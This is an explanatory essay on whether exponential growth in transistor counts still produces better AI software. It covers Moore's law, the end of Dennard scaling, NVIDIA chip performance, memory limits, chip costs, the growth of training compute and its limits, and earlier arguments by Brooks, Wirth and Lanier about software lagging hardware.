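# Whether growth in transistor counts still produces better AI software

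## What transistor counts, compute and software quality mean

A transistor is an electrical switch, small enough that a computer chip can hold billions of them. Chip makers have raised the number of transistors per chip exponentially since the 1960s, a trend called Moore's law. Software has not improved along a comparable trend, and programmers have long complained that it gets slower about as quickly as hardware gets faster. Modern artificial intelligence makes the comparison newly relevant, because its developers use computing hardware to make the program as well as to run it. Does AI software improve as hardware grows, and does anything guarantee that it will continue to?

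"More hardware" and "better software" are both vague. "More hardware" might mean more transistors on a chip, more arithmetic per second, or more total arithmetic used for one program. "Better software" might mean a program that can do harder things, or one that people can leave to do a job unsupervised. An argument that starts from a transistor chart and ends with a claim about AI can easily switch between these meanings without anyone noticing.

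### Transistors, chips and Moore's law

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. Engineers wire a few of these switches into a logic gate, which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a one or a zero. They then wire gates into circuits that add and multiply. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds these circuits on one piece of silicon.

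Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained how the number of components (transistors, resistors and so on) on a chip affects the cost of each one. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each gets cheaper. But a more crowded chip is more likely to contain a defect, and past a certain point manufacturers throw away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He based the trend on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History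 Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law.

Ten years later the industry had kept to that line, and Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by cause. From the single transistor of 1959 to a memory chip of 1975, annual doubling meant a 65,000-fold rise. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines and spacings for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness" in circuits and devices, mostly wasting less of the surface on wiring and isolation. Moore judged that cleverness could add perhaps another factor of four, while chips could keep getting larger and lines finer. He therefore forecast that doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade. That rate fits the breakdown reasonably well, since a 640-fold rise over sixteen years is a doubling about every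 21 months. Over ten years, annual doubling multiplies the count about a thousandfold, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

Moore's 1965 paper concerns the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, while the curve in his 1975 paper shows the number of components on complex chips by year of introduction. The usual modern wording, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, leaves out price. If chips kept gaining transistors after transistors stopped getting cheaper, people could reasonably disagree about whether Moore's law still held.

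Moore's law isn't based on a physical principle either. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers took the predicted rate as their target and worked to meet it. The rate applies only to chips and doesn't measure the quality of the programs that run on them.

### Operations and compute

Transistors matter to AI because they do arithmetic. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format that, like scientific notation, can hold very large and very small values. In AI, "compute" means calculation in large amounts, but people use the word loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI by an international group of experts, uses it for chips together with the software and infrastructure around them, and notes that it can also mean calculations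 per second or the processors alone. The most useful meaning for questions about progress is the total number of operations a task takes. Training compute is the total used to make one model, and inference compute is the total the finished model uses while answering.

Training compute is a product of four numbers, as an essay on chips and AI in the magazine Asterisk sets out:

training compute = number of processors × peak operations per second × training time × utilization

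Utilization is the share of time that processors spend calculating rather than waiting for data. In a hypothetical training run, 10,000 processors, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds) at 50% utilization. The formula does not include the number of transistors on a processor. That number affects each processor's peak speed, but a company can also raise the total by buying more processors or running them for longer, which is how training compute has grown much faster than Moore's law.

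### How developers make an AI model

People write most programs as explicit instructions, but a modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight, which nobody sets by hand. The network takes its input as a list of numbers, each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, and the last layer produces the output.

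In the first stage, pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text, and often images and audio, through the network. A language model predicts the next piece of text. The training program measures how far off the prediction was, which researchers call the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use for carrying out requests.

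Developers then train the base model further. They may first give it examples of good answers to imitate, and then they use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers or takes actions, each one is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs.

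Once a model is in use, each answer requires inference compute. Reasoning models use much more of it because they generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Users seldom interact with a model directly. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models, which have included GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers can improve such a system without changing the models' weights.

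An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result. In a neural network, the weights take the place of hand-written steps, so people in the field mostly use the word for the method that produces the weights: the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting it, and the order and manner of training. They disagree about whether the method includes the data. Analysts often define "algorithmic progress" as whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute, which includes gains from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that a large part of this remainder comes from data, and that compute, algorithms and data should be three separate terms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* keeps data in the definition but concedes that this makes "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. "Software progress" is a safer name for any change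 in algorithms, data or training technique that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute.

### Two senses of software quality

*Systems and software engineering* (2023), the ISO/IEC international standard on software quality, lists nine characteristics of a software product, from compatibility with other products to safety. Most of them have little to do with transistor counts. The two senses of quality that matter most to whether hardware growth improves AI software are how much capability a program gets from a given amount of compute and how far people can depend on it in use.

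Capability is what a model can do, meaning which tasks and how hard. Researchers test it with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Any one benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks and models on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a number that sets how steeply the score climbs, and σ an S-shaped function that turns any value into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. The scale has no natural zero and no natural unit, and Ho and colleagues had to pin it down by giving one benchmark a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. A difference between two models therefore means something, but a ratio does not, just as 20 degrees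 Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

Capability can't literally be divided by compute, so a workable measure of "capability per unit of compute" holds one of them fixed. One can keep compute the same and measure how much more capable the new method's model is, or keep capability the same and measure how much less compute the new method needs. Only the comparison at equal capability gives a proper ratio. If an old method takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some level of capability and a new one takes 2 × 10²⁴, the compute-equivalent gain is four, because the old method needs four times as much compute to match the new one.

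If a new model outperforms an old one using the same compute, algorithmic efficiency has improved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes this from hardware price performance, the number of operations that a dollar buys. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of a training run, while a more efficient method reduces the number of operations it needs. The comparison also has to account for inference compute. If the new model uses the same training compute but ten times as much inference compute per answer, some of its advantage may come from hardware.

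*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as a system's ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. An error rate that nobody minds in film recommendations would be intolerable in drug doses, so the same program can be dependable for one use and not for another.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts for AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as produce text. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when rerun under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes with a reworded instruction or a broken tool. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is how bad the damage is when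 the agent fails. The paper treats all four as independent of raw capability, so a weaker system may be highly reliable within its limits.

An invented example shows how AI software can improve in one sense of quality without improving in the other. An online shop uses an AI model to settle 100 kinds of refund claims. The old model always settles 60 kinds correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong. The shop then switches to a model trained with a better method but the same compute, meaning exactly as many operations. The new model has an 80% chance of settling any claim correctly. Average success across the 100 kinds rises from 60% to 80%, a clear gain in capability.

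The new model is less consistent than the old one. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the outcome never varies and 0 when the model succeeds half the time. The old model scores 1 on every kind of claim, and the new one scores 0.36. Once the staff knew which 60 kinds of claim the old model could handle, they could give it those without checking the results, but they have to check everything the new model does.

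Suppose next that an update leaves the success rate at 80% but makes the model mark exactly the claims it is about to get wrong. The model is no more capable, but it is much more dependable because the staff now need to check only a fifth of the claims.

### Two senses of keeping pace

Software can "keep pace" with hardware in two senses. In the stronger sense, performance at fixed compute must rise as fast as compute does, so if compute grows sixteenfold, methods must also become sixteen times as efficient. In the weaker sense, each increase in compute must only continue to produce a similar gain in capability.

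Whether returns are steady or diminishing depends on the unit used to measure added resources. In a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the training compute, data and inference compute used for it. Under that rule, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, while each extra operation adds less than the one before. Doubling is the natural unit because hardware has itself grown by repeated doubling.

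A simplified formula, which leaves out inference compute, holds the two readings apart:

capability = k × log₂(training compute × compute-equivalent gain)

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. The number k is how many points of capability each doubling of effective compute adds. Software contributes as much as hardware if algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as training compute. Returns are steady if k stays constant.

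Two hypothetical cases show how the same gain in capability can have different causes. In both, training compute doubles four times. In the first, methods do not improve and each doubling of effective compute adds 2 points of capability (k = 2), so capability rises by 8 points. Returns are steady, but software contributes nothing, and a training run of the old size gives the old result. In the second, methods improve sixteenfold, matching the growth in hardware, but returns halve as k falls to 1. Effective compute doubles eight times, and capability again rises by 8 points. An observer who sees only the capability curve cannot tell these cases apart, although they suggest quite different outcomes if the supply of new chips slows.

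Under this formula, capability rises in a straight line when compute grows exponentially, which can look like software falling behind. The same progress is exponential on some other measures, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues convert their capability score into a time horizon with an exponential formula, so each added point multiplies the length of the task by the same factor.

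### From transistors to dependable work

More transistors contribute to useful AI work through a series of steps, and the gain can differ at each one. A chip's operations per second depend on its design and on how quickly data can reach it, as well as on its transistor count. The number of operations used in training depends on how many chips a developer can buy, power and keep busy. The capability that training produces depends on the method and the data as well as on the number of operations. That capability leads to dependable work only if failures are rare enough and mild enough for the job. A doubling in transistor count can therefore have a smaller effect on the final work if one step weakens, or a larger effect if developers spend more on chips or find a better method.

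## How transistors become computing power for AI

### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades a smaller transistor was also a faster one, and a chip packed with more of them used no more power than the chip it replaced. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. A transistor uses energy whenever it switches, because switching means charging or draining its gate, the terminal that controls the current. The power it needs is roughly

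power per transistor = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance of the gate (how much charge it holds per volt), V the supply voltage and f the number of switches per second.

If a manufacturer makes every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lowers the voltage by the same factor, capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by a factor of about 2. The transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, because less charge has to move a shorter distance. Multiplied together, these changes halve the power each transistor uses. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many, each 40% faster, and gives off the same heat as the old one. If all of them do useful arithmetic, the chip does 2.8 times as much per second without using more power.

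The calculation depends on voltage falling as transistors shrink. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt that designers take off the switching threshold. By the mid-2000s, leakage accounted for a large part of a processor's power, and manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink and speed-up leave power per transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice as much heat. Manufacturers gave up the extra speed to avoid the extra heat. Clock speeds, the rates at which processors step through their work, have been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk.

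Shrinking transistors still helps, but much less than it did under Dennard scaling. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, names each generation of its manufacturing process (each "node") after a length, such as 3 or 2 nanometers, that no longer matches the size of any particular part. For the step from 3 to 2 nanometers, TSMC reports 15% more speed or 30% less power, with slightly more than 1.15 times the density. Designers have to trade speed against power savings. Dennard scaling gave them both 40% more speed and half the power per transistor, at double the density.

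### What added transistors do now

Because clock speeds are no longer rising, designers use extra transistors to do more things at once. They add arithmetic units that work in parallel, memory close to those units, and circuits that do one kind of calculation efficiently.

Neural networks suit chips that do many calculations at once. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the chip combines a table of inputs with a table of weights. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions. None of the million results depends on any other, so thousands of units can share the work, whereas programs written by hand are seldom so easy to divide. Graphics processors (GPUs) already had many parallel units to compute the many pixels on a screen, and the American chip designer NVIDIA developed its AI chips from them. Its newest,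 Rubin, has 896 units for multiplying small matrices, according to NVIDIA.

Specialized circuits save energy as well as time. A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to fetch and decode instructions and collect the numbers they apply to. In the conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist gave the example of a processor that uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to carry out an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers, of which the addition itself takes 0.032 (Dally, 2023). In an article in Communications of the ACM, Paul Kelly of Imperial College London calls the overhead of general-purpose hardware the "Turing tariff", and Charles Leiserson of MIT warns that special-purpose hardware has to be busy most of the time to justify the area it takes up. Neural networks easily meet that condition.

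### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Dally traced the peak speed of a single NVIDIA chip running a finished model. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, the P100 of 2016 about 21 trillion, and the H100 of 2022 about 4,000 trillion, a thousand times as many as the K20X. He split the gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process technology) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

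The largest factor was the use of less precise numbers. The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can use 8-bit ones. Neural networks can use less precise numbers because each result is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel. A multiplier combines each digit of one number with each digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. An 8-bit multiplier therefore needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one. In Dally's figures, for an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometers and an 8-bit integer multiplier only 282.

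A chip spends a smaller share of its energy on overhead when each instruction does more arithmetic. On an NVIDIA chip, the overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its numbers uses about 30 picojoules. If the instruction performs one 16-bit multiply-and-add, the arithmetic uses 1.5 picojoules, so overhead is 95% of the total. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, which reduces overhead to about a fifth of the total.

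Process technology covers the four manufacturing generations from 28 to 5 nanometers. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which the H100 can do when the developer has set two of every four neighboring weights to zero. Without those zeros, its peak is 2,000 trillion operations a second, so the thousandfold figure overstates the gain for models that lack them.

The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, an elevenfold increase, so peak operations per transistor rose about 90-fold. Dally's factor of 2.5 for process technology probably understates what the extra transistors contributed, since NVIDIA needed many of them to build the matrix units that he credits to instructions. At equal precision, NVIDIA rates the H100 generation at 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, 17 times the K20X, which is much closer to the growth in transistors than to the thousandfold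 gain in peak operations.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Peak 32-bit operations per second | Peak operations per second in a low-precision format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 7.1 billion | 3.9 trillion | none |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 67 trillion | 4,000 trillion (8-bit, half the weights zero) |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 208 billion | 80 trillion | 10,000 trillion (4-bit) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 130 trillion | 35,000 trillion (4-bit, training) |

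From the K20X to Rubin, the transistor count rose 47-fold in fourteen years, doubling about every two and a half years. Some of that growth comes from packaging. A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, can expose only a limited area at once, so NVIDIA builds Blackwell and Rubin from two pieces of silicon each and counts the transistors on both. NVIDIA has also prioritized AI in deciding how to use its transistors. From Blackwell to Rubin, the transistor count and 32-bit speed each rose 1.6-fold, while 4-bit training speed rose 3.5-fold. Speed on the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations use fell from 40 to 33 trillion operations a second (outside the matrix units).

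In a Singapore lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the gain at 5,000-fold over twelve years and again credited most of it to number formats, instructions, sparsity and packaging.

Some of these sources of improvement are close to running out. AI number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). NVIDIA lists Rubin at 4,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, so the first halving of precision more than quadruples speed and the second only doubles it. Cutting instruction overhead also has limited gains left. Once it is 30 picojoules out of 140, removing it completely would let a chip do only about 1.3 times as much arithmetic for the same energy. Dally listed other directions, including logarithmic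 number formats, more sparsity and memory stacked in three dimensions, but designers cannot repeat the move from 32 bits to 4.

### The memory bottleneck

A processor must move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units before it can compute with them. Most of a model's weights sit in DRAM, a dense and cheap kind of memory on separate chips. The processor has a much smaller amount of SRAM, which is faster but takes up more room per bit. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small SRAM next to the arithmetic unit and 640 picojoules from DRAM. Multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, so one DRAM read uses as much energy as about 170 multiplications.

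Arithmetic and memory have diverged even more in speed than in energy. Over twenty years, peak arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold while the rate at which DRAM delivers data rose 30-fold, according to a 2023 essay in Asterisk. Calls to memory took up 40% of training time for even the most efficient models of that period.

How much slow memory holds back a chip depends on how often the chip can reuse each number it fetches. When it multiplies two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, it reads two million numbers and does a billion multiply-and-adds, or 500 for each number read. Training gets this kind of reuse because it processes many examples at once. A model answering one user produces its text one piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each piece.

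Suppose a model has 200 billion 8-bit weights and the chip needs all of them for every piece of text. The weights fill 200 gigabytes. Rubin can read up to 22 terabytes a second from memory, so one pass through the weights takes about 9 milliseconds. The pass requires about 400 billion arithmetic operations, which take roughly 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. With only one user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. To keep them busy, the chip would have to answer about 400 users at once, applying each pass to all of them. Serving more users also takes more memory, because the chip has to keep a separate record of each conversation. NVIDIA describes this phase of a model's work as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound".

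Designers have eased the problem by stacking DRAM chips and placing the stacks next to the processor, an arrangement called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to NVIDIA's technical description, Rubin reads from memory 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell, but the company's specification page lists 19.2 terabytes a second, which would make it 2.4 times as fast. Both gains are smaller than the 3.5-fold gain in 4-bit training speed.

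A chip's arithmetic speed is an incomplete guide to how much text it can generate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic alone. Recent systems have evidently eased the limits that memory and the links between chips placed on agents.

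Memory speed has also been a poor basis for predicting that training compute would stop growing. An essay in Asterisk calculated that if memory speed kept to its old trend and developers let data transfer take at most twice as long, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030, a world that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The essay listed ways around this limit, including stacked memory and training methods that access memory less often. Developers also bought far more chips, each with its own memory.

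### Why on-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking

Keeping more data in SRAM would avoid many trips to DRAM, but recent manufacturing advances have helped SRAM much less than arithmetic circuits. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit with six transistors. Four of them form two pairs that hold each other in one of two states, and the transistors must match closely for that state to be stable. This gets harder as transistors shrink, because random differences between them matter more. Designers also saved space in logic circuits by using fewer of the silicon fins that carry current, but the densest SRAM cells already used the minimum.

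TSMC's densest memory cell measured 0.021 square micrometers at both the 5-nanometer node and the main version of the 3-nanometer node. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported this lack of change, although TSMC said that logic shrank by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. The cell is the same size at 2 nanometers, according to TSMC's research summary *Memory*, but TSMC packs 38.1 megabits into a square millimeter there, 1.1 times as many as at the previous node. Lammers, writing in Semiconductor Digest, gives 32 megabits for the 5-nanometer generation, so density rose about 19% over two full nodes. TSMC's newer 2-nanometer design for the VLSI Symposium (2026) has 37.4 megabits per square millimeter.

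Because the cell did not shrink, the improvement has to come from the surrounding circuits that read and write the cells. Even removing those circuits entirely would raise density by no more than a quarter, because cells of 0.021 square micrometers laid edge to edge would hold about 48 megabits per square millimeter.

WikiChip Fuse calculated how a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, would shrink with newer manufacturing processes. At 16 nanometers the chip measures 255 square millimeters, and SRAM takes up 17.6% of it. At 5 nanometers it measures 56 square millimeters, with 22.5% for SRAM, and at 3 nanometers it measures 44, with nearly 30% for SRAM. From 5 to 3 nanometers, the logic gets much smaller but the memory stays about the same size. Designers who want arithmetic and memory to grow together therefore have to give memory a rising share of the chip.

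### What a transistor and an operation cost

Moore's original argument in 1965 was about cost, and the cost of a transistor is no longer falling. Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that it stopped falling at the 28-nanometer node in 2011. Transistors have since become more expensive, and at 3 nanometers they cost about what they did in 2005. Patel and Ahmad (2022), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, date the change a decade later, to the 3-nanometer node, where they wrote that shrinking "finally costs more". By either account, putting more transistors on a chip now raises its cost.

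NVIDIA's H100 gave buyers no more transistors per dollar than its P100 had six years earlier. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and had 15.3 billion transistors, or 2.7 million per dollar. The H100 cost $34,000 in 2022 and had 2.4 million per dollar. Those prices also cover memory and NVIDIA's profit, so they don't isolate the cost of making a transistor.

Nvidia's H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its P100, according to Epoch AI. It costs six times as much and is about a hundred times as fast, if one counts 16-bit operations on the P100 and 8-bit operations on the H100. At 32 bits, the P100 performs about 10.6 trillion operations a second and the H100 67 trillion, a gain that only just offsets the higher price. Practically all of the seventeenfold improvement therefore came from lower precision and from circuits designed for it. Epoch AI finds that computation per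 dollar has grown roughly 1.3-fold a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years.

### Why training compute has outrun transistor counts

The compute used to train AI models has grown far faster than the speed of any single chip. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. For the largest models since 2020, the estimate is about 5 a year, with a range of 4 to 6. These figures are estimates by outsiders because developers seldom publish how much compute they use.

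Transistors can explain only a small part of that growth. If transistor counts double every two years and chip speed rises in proportion, a chip becomes 4 times as fast in four years. Over the same period, compute that grows fivefold a year becomes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as large, so other sources must supply the remaining factor of about 156. Because growth factors multiply, logarithms give a fair comparison. Since log 4 / log 625 is about 0.22, transistors supply about a fifth of the growth.

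Epoch AI fitted trends to the factors in training compute for the largest models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and training time 1.53 times. On a log scale, chip speed accounts for about 27% of the growth in compute, the number of chips for 41% and training time for 33%. Chip speed rose partly through lower precision, so 27% is an upper estimate for the contribution of transistors, and it agrees reasonably well with the calculation above. The breakdown leaves out a fourth factor, utilization, which seems to have improved by about 1.1 times a year. Developers disclosed enough to estimate utilization for only 22 models.

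Much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, increasing training compute fivefold a year requires nearly fourfold annual growth in spending. Developers have raised their budgets at about that rate. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals also include the cost of serving users and running experiments.

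AI data centers have grown along with budgets. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Tennessee, with computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold a year. Adding chips is less efficient than making each one faster, because processors working on the same model have to exchange data and spend more time waiting for it as their number grows.

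### How long hardware growth can last

Training time will probably be the first source of growth to reach its limit. Training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. If training time then stopped growing and the other two trends since 2018 continued, training compute would grow about 2.4 times a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster.

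The world's chip production limits how long leading AI developers can keep expanding their computing power so quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and that adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the share under half. If these developers' computing power grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, rising from 25% to 100% in two years. After that, they could grow only as fast as production.

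Production is hard to speed up because a manufacturer needs about two years to upgrade a chip factory significantly, and the very largest data centers can take four to five years from announcement to completion, according to Epoch AI. Memory is a separate constraint, since a new chip factory does little good without enough memory for its chips. Three companies make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI considers HBM perhaps the tightest limit on production as of late 2025.

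The power AI chips need grows roughly in proportion to spending on them. A chip draws around 1,000 watts, and AI data centers together draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of new chips doubles about every 2.7 years. But computation per dollar improves at almost the same rate, so the power needed per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat.

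Spending may be the hardest limit to raise. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that rate. The world's AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power every year, spending would have to rise about 1.9-fold a year to keep new computing power growing 2.5-fold. After four more years, it would reach around $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the world's current annual output. Unless AI earned enough to pay for it, growth at that rate would stop before then.

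Physics limits how small transistors can get. Asterisk cited an estimate that heat will make transistors switch at random once their gates are 4 to 5 nanometers long, a size manufacturers could reach by 2030. It also cited a forecast by Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's planning body, that the light-based printing of circuits will reach its limits around 2029. Designers can still stack transistors in layers, but the layers trap heat. Neil Thompson of MIT told Communications of the ACM that he expects stacking, like multicore processors, to bring an early gain and then diminishing returns. Transistor growth accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in AI computing power, so a halt there would slow that growth less than a halt in spending.

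The broad forecasts are more optimistic than this list of limits suggests. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of around 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by then, limited first by power and then by chip production. According to The Decoder's summary, a single site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts and a network of sites 2 to 45. Manufacturers could make the equivalent of 100 million H100s for AI training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later reached a similar conclusion and listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

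The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The largest data centers have kept doubling in size, while growth in total chip output has slowed from its 2023 pace to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the gap before sales of Rubin chips are counted. Growth of several-fold a year until the end of the decade is plausible if investors keep paying for it.

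A commenter in the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects training systems to reach 5 gigawatts between 2029 and 2031. Beyond that size, the commenter argues, the compute used for pretraining will grow little faster than the computing power a dollar buys. This is one person's estimate, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. If compute grew 1.3 times a year, the fivefold increase that developers recently achieved in one year would take about six years.

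## What faster hardware did for programs written by hand

Hardware improved exponentially for decades before AI models became useful, and for most of that time people wrote programs as explicit instructions. Several well-known computer scientists concluded that the hardware had done little to improve the quality of those programs. Skeptics later used the same argument against forecasts that growing computer power would produce machine intelligence.

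### Why programmers expected software to lag

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, a large and notoriously late project. In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), he predicted that no single new tool or management method would make programmers ten times as productive, or programs ten times as reliable, within a decade. He divided the difficulty of programming into "essence" and "accidents". The essence is working out what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. The accidents are the obstacles to expressing that design in a form a machine can run, such as clumsy languages and slow computers.

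If a programmer spends a share a of the working day on accidents, removing all of them multiplies output by 1/(1 − a). A tenfold gain requires accidents to take up 90% of the day, and Brooks doubted that they still did. High-level languages, which spare programmers from directing each movement of data inside the processor, had already brought a fivefold gain. He expected faster computers to help much less. If a programmer spends one hour of an eight-hour day waiting for the machine, a computer ten times as fast saves 54 minutes and raises output by about 13%, and an infinitely fast one raises it by 14%.

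Brooks thought hardware was unusual because its performance for the price had risen a millionfold in thirty years, faster than any other technology in history. Computers contain many copies of the same elements, whereas a program has few repeated parts, because programmers turn anything that repeats into a single shared routine. A larger program therefore has more different parts, and the number of possible interactions between them grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

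Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, complained in the magazine Computer (1995) about how large programs had become. Around 1970, he recalled, a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995 editors needed about a hundred times as much, though their basic job was still to insert, delete and move text. He repeated a half-joking law, which he credited to Reiser, that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. Programmers now usually call it Wirth's law.

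Wirth blamed commercial pressure for the size of programs. Vendors added almost any feature that customers wanted, gave every customer all the features, and rushed to release their products, because the first product on the market usually beat a better one that came later. Faster hardware hid the resulting inefficiency. To show that programs didn't have to be so large, Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, an operating system with its own compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and editors. They finished it in three years, and its core took up less than 200,000 bytes.

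Oberon is good evidence that vendors could have written much smaller programs, but weaker evidence that customers got nothing for the extra size, since the basic system worked only with text and had no pictures or icons. Wirth gave memory sizes but no running times, and he conceded that nobody could prove or refute the laws he cited about software size and speed.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, applied the complaint to AI in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay on the website Edge. Lanier granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but saw "a reverse Moore's Law" in most other software. He mainly blamed brittleness. A small error or mismatch can stop a program completely, and large programs accumulate old code whose parts don't quite fit together. He saw no evidence that faster chips could overcome these problems without new ideas.

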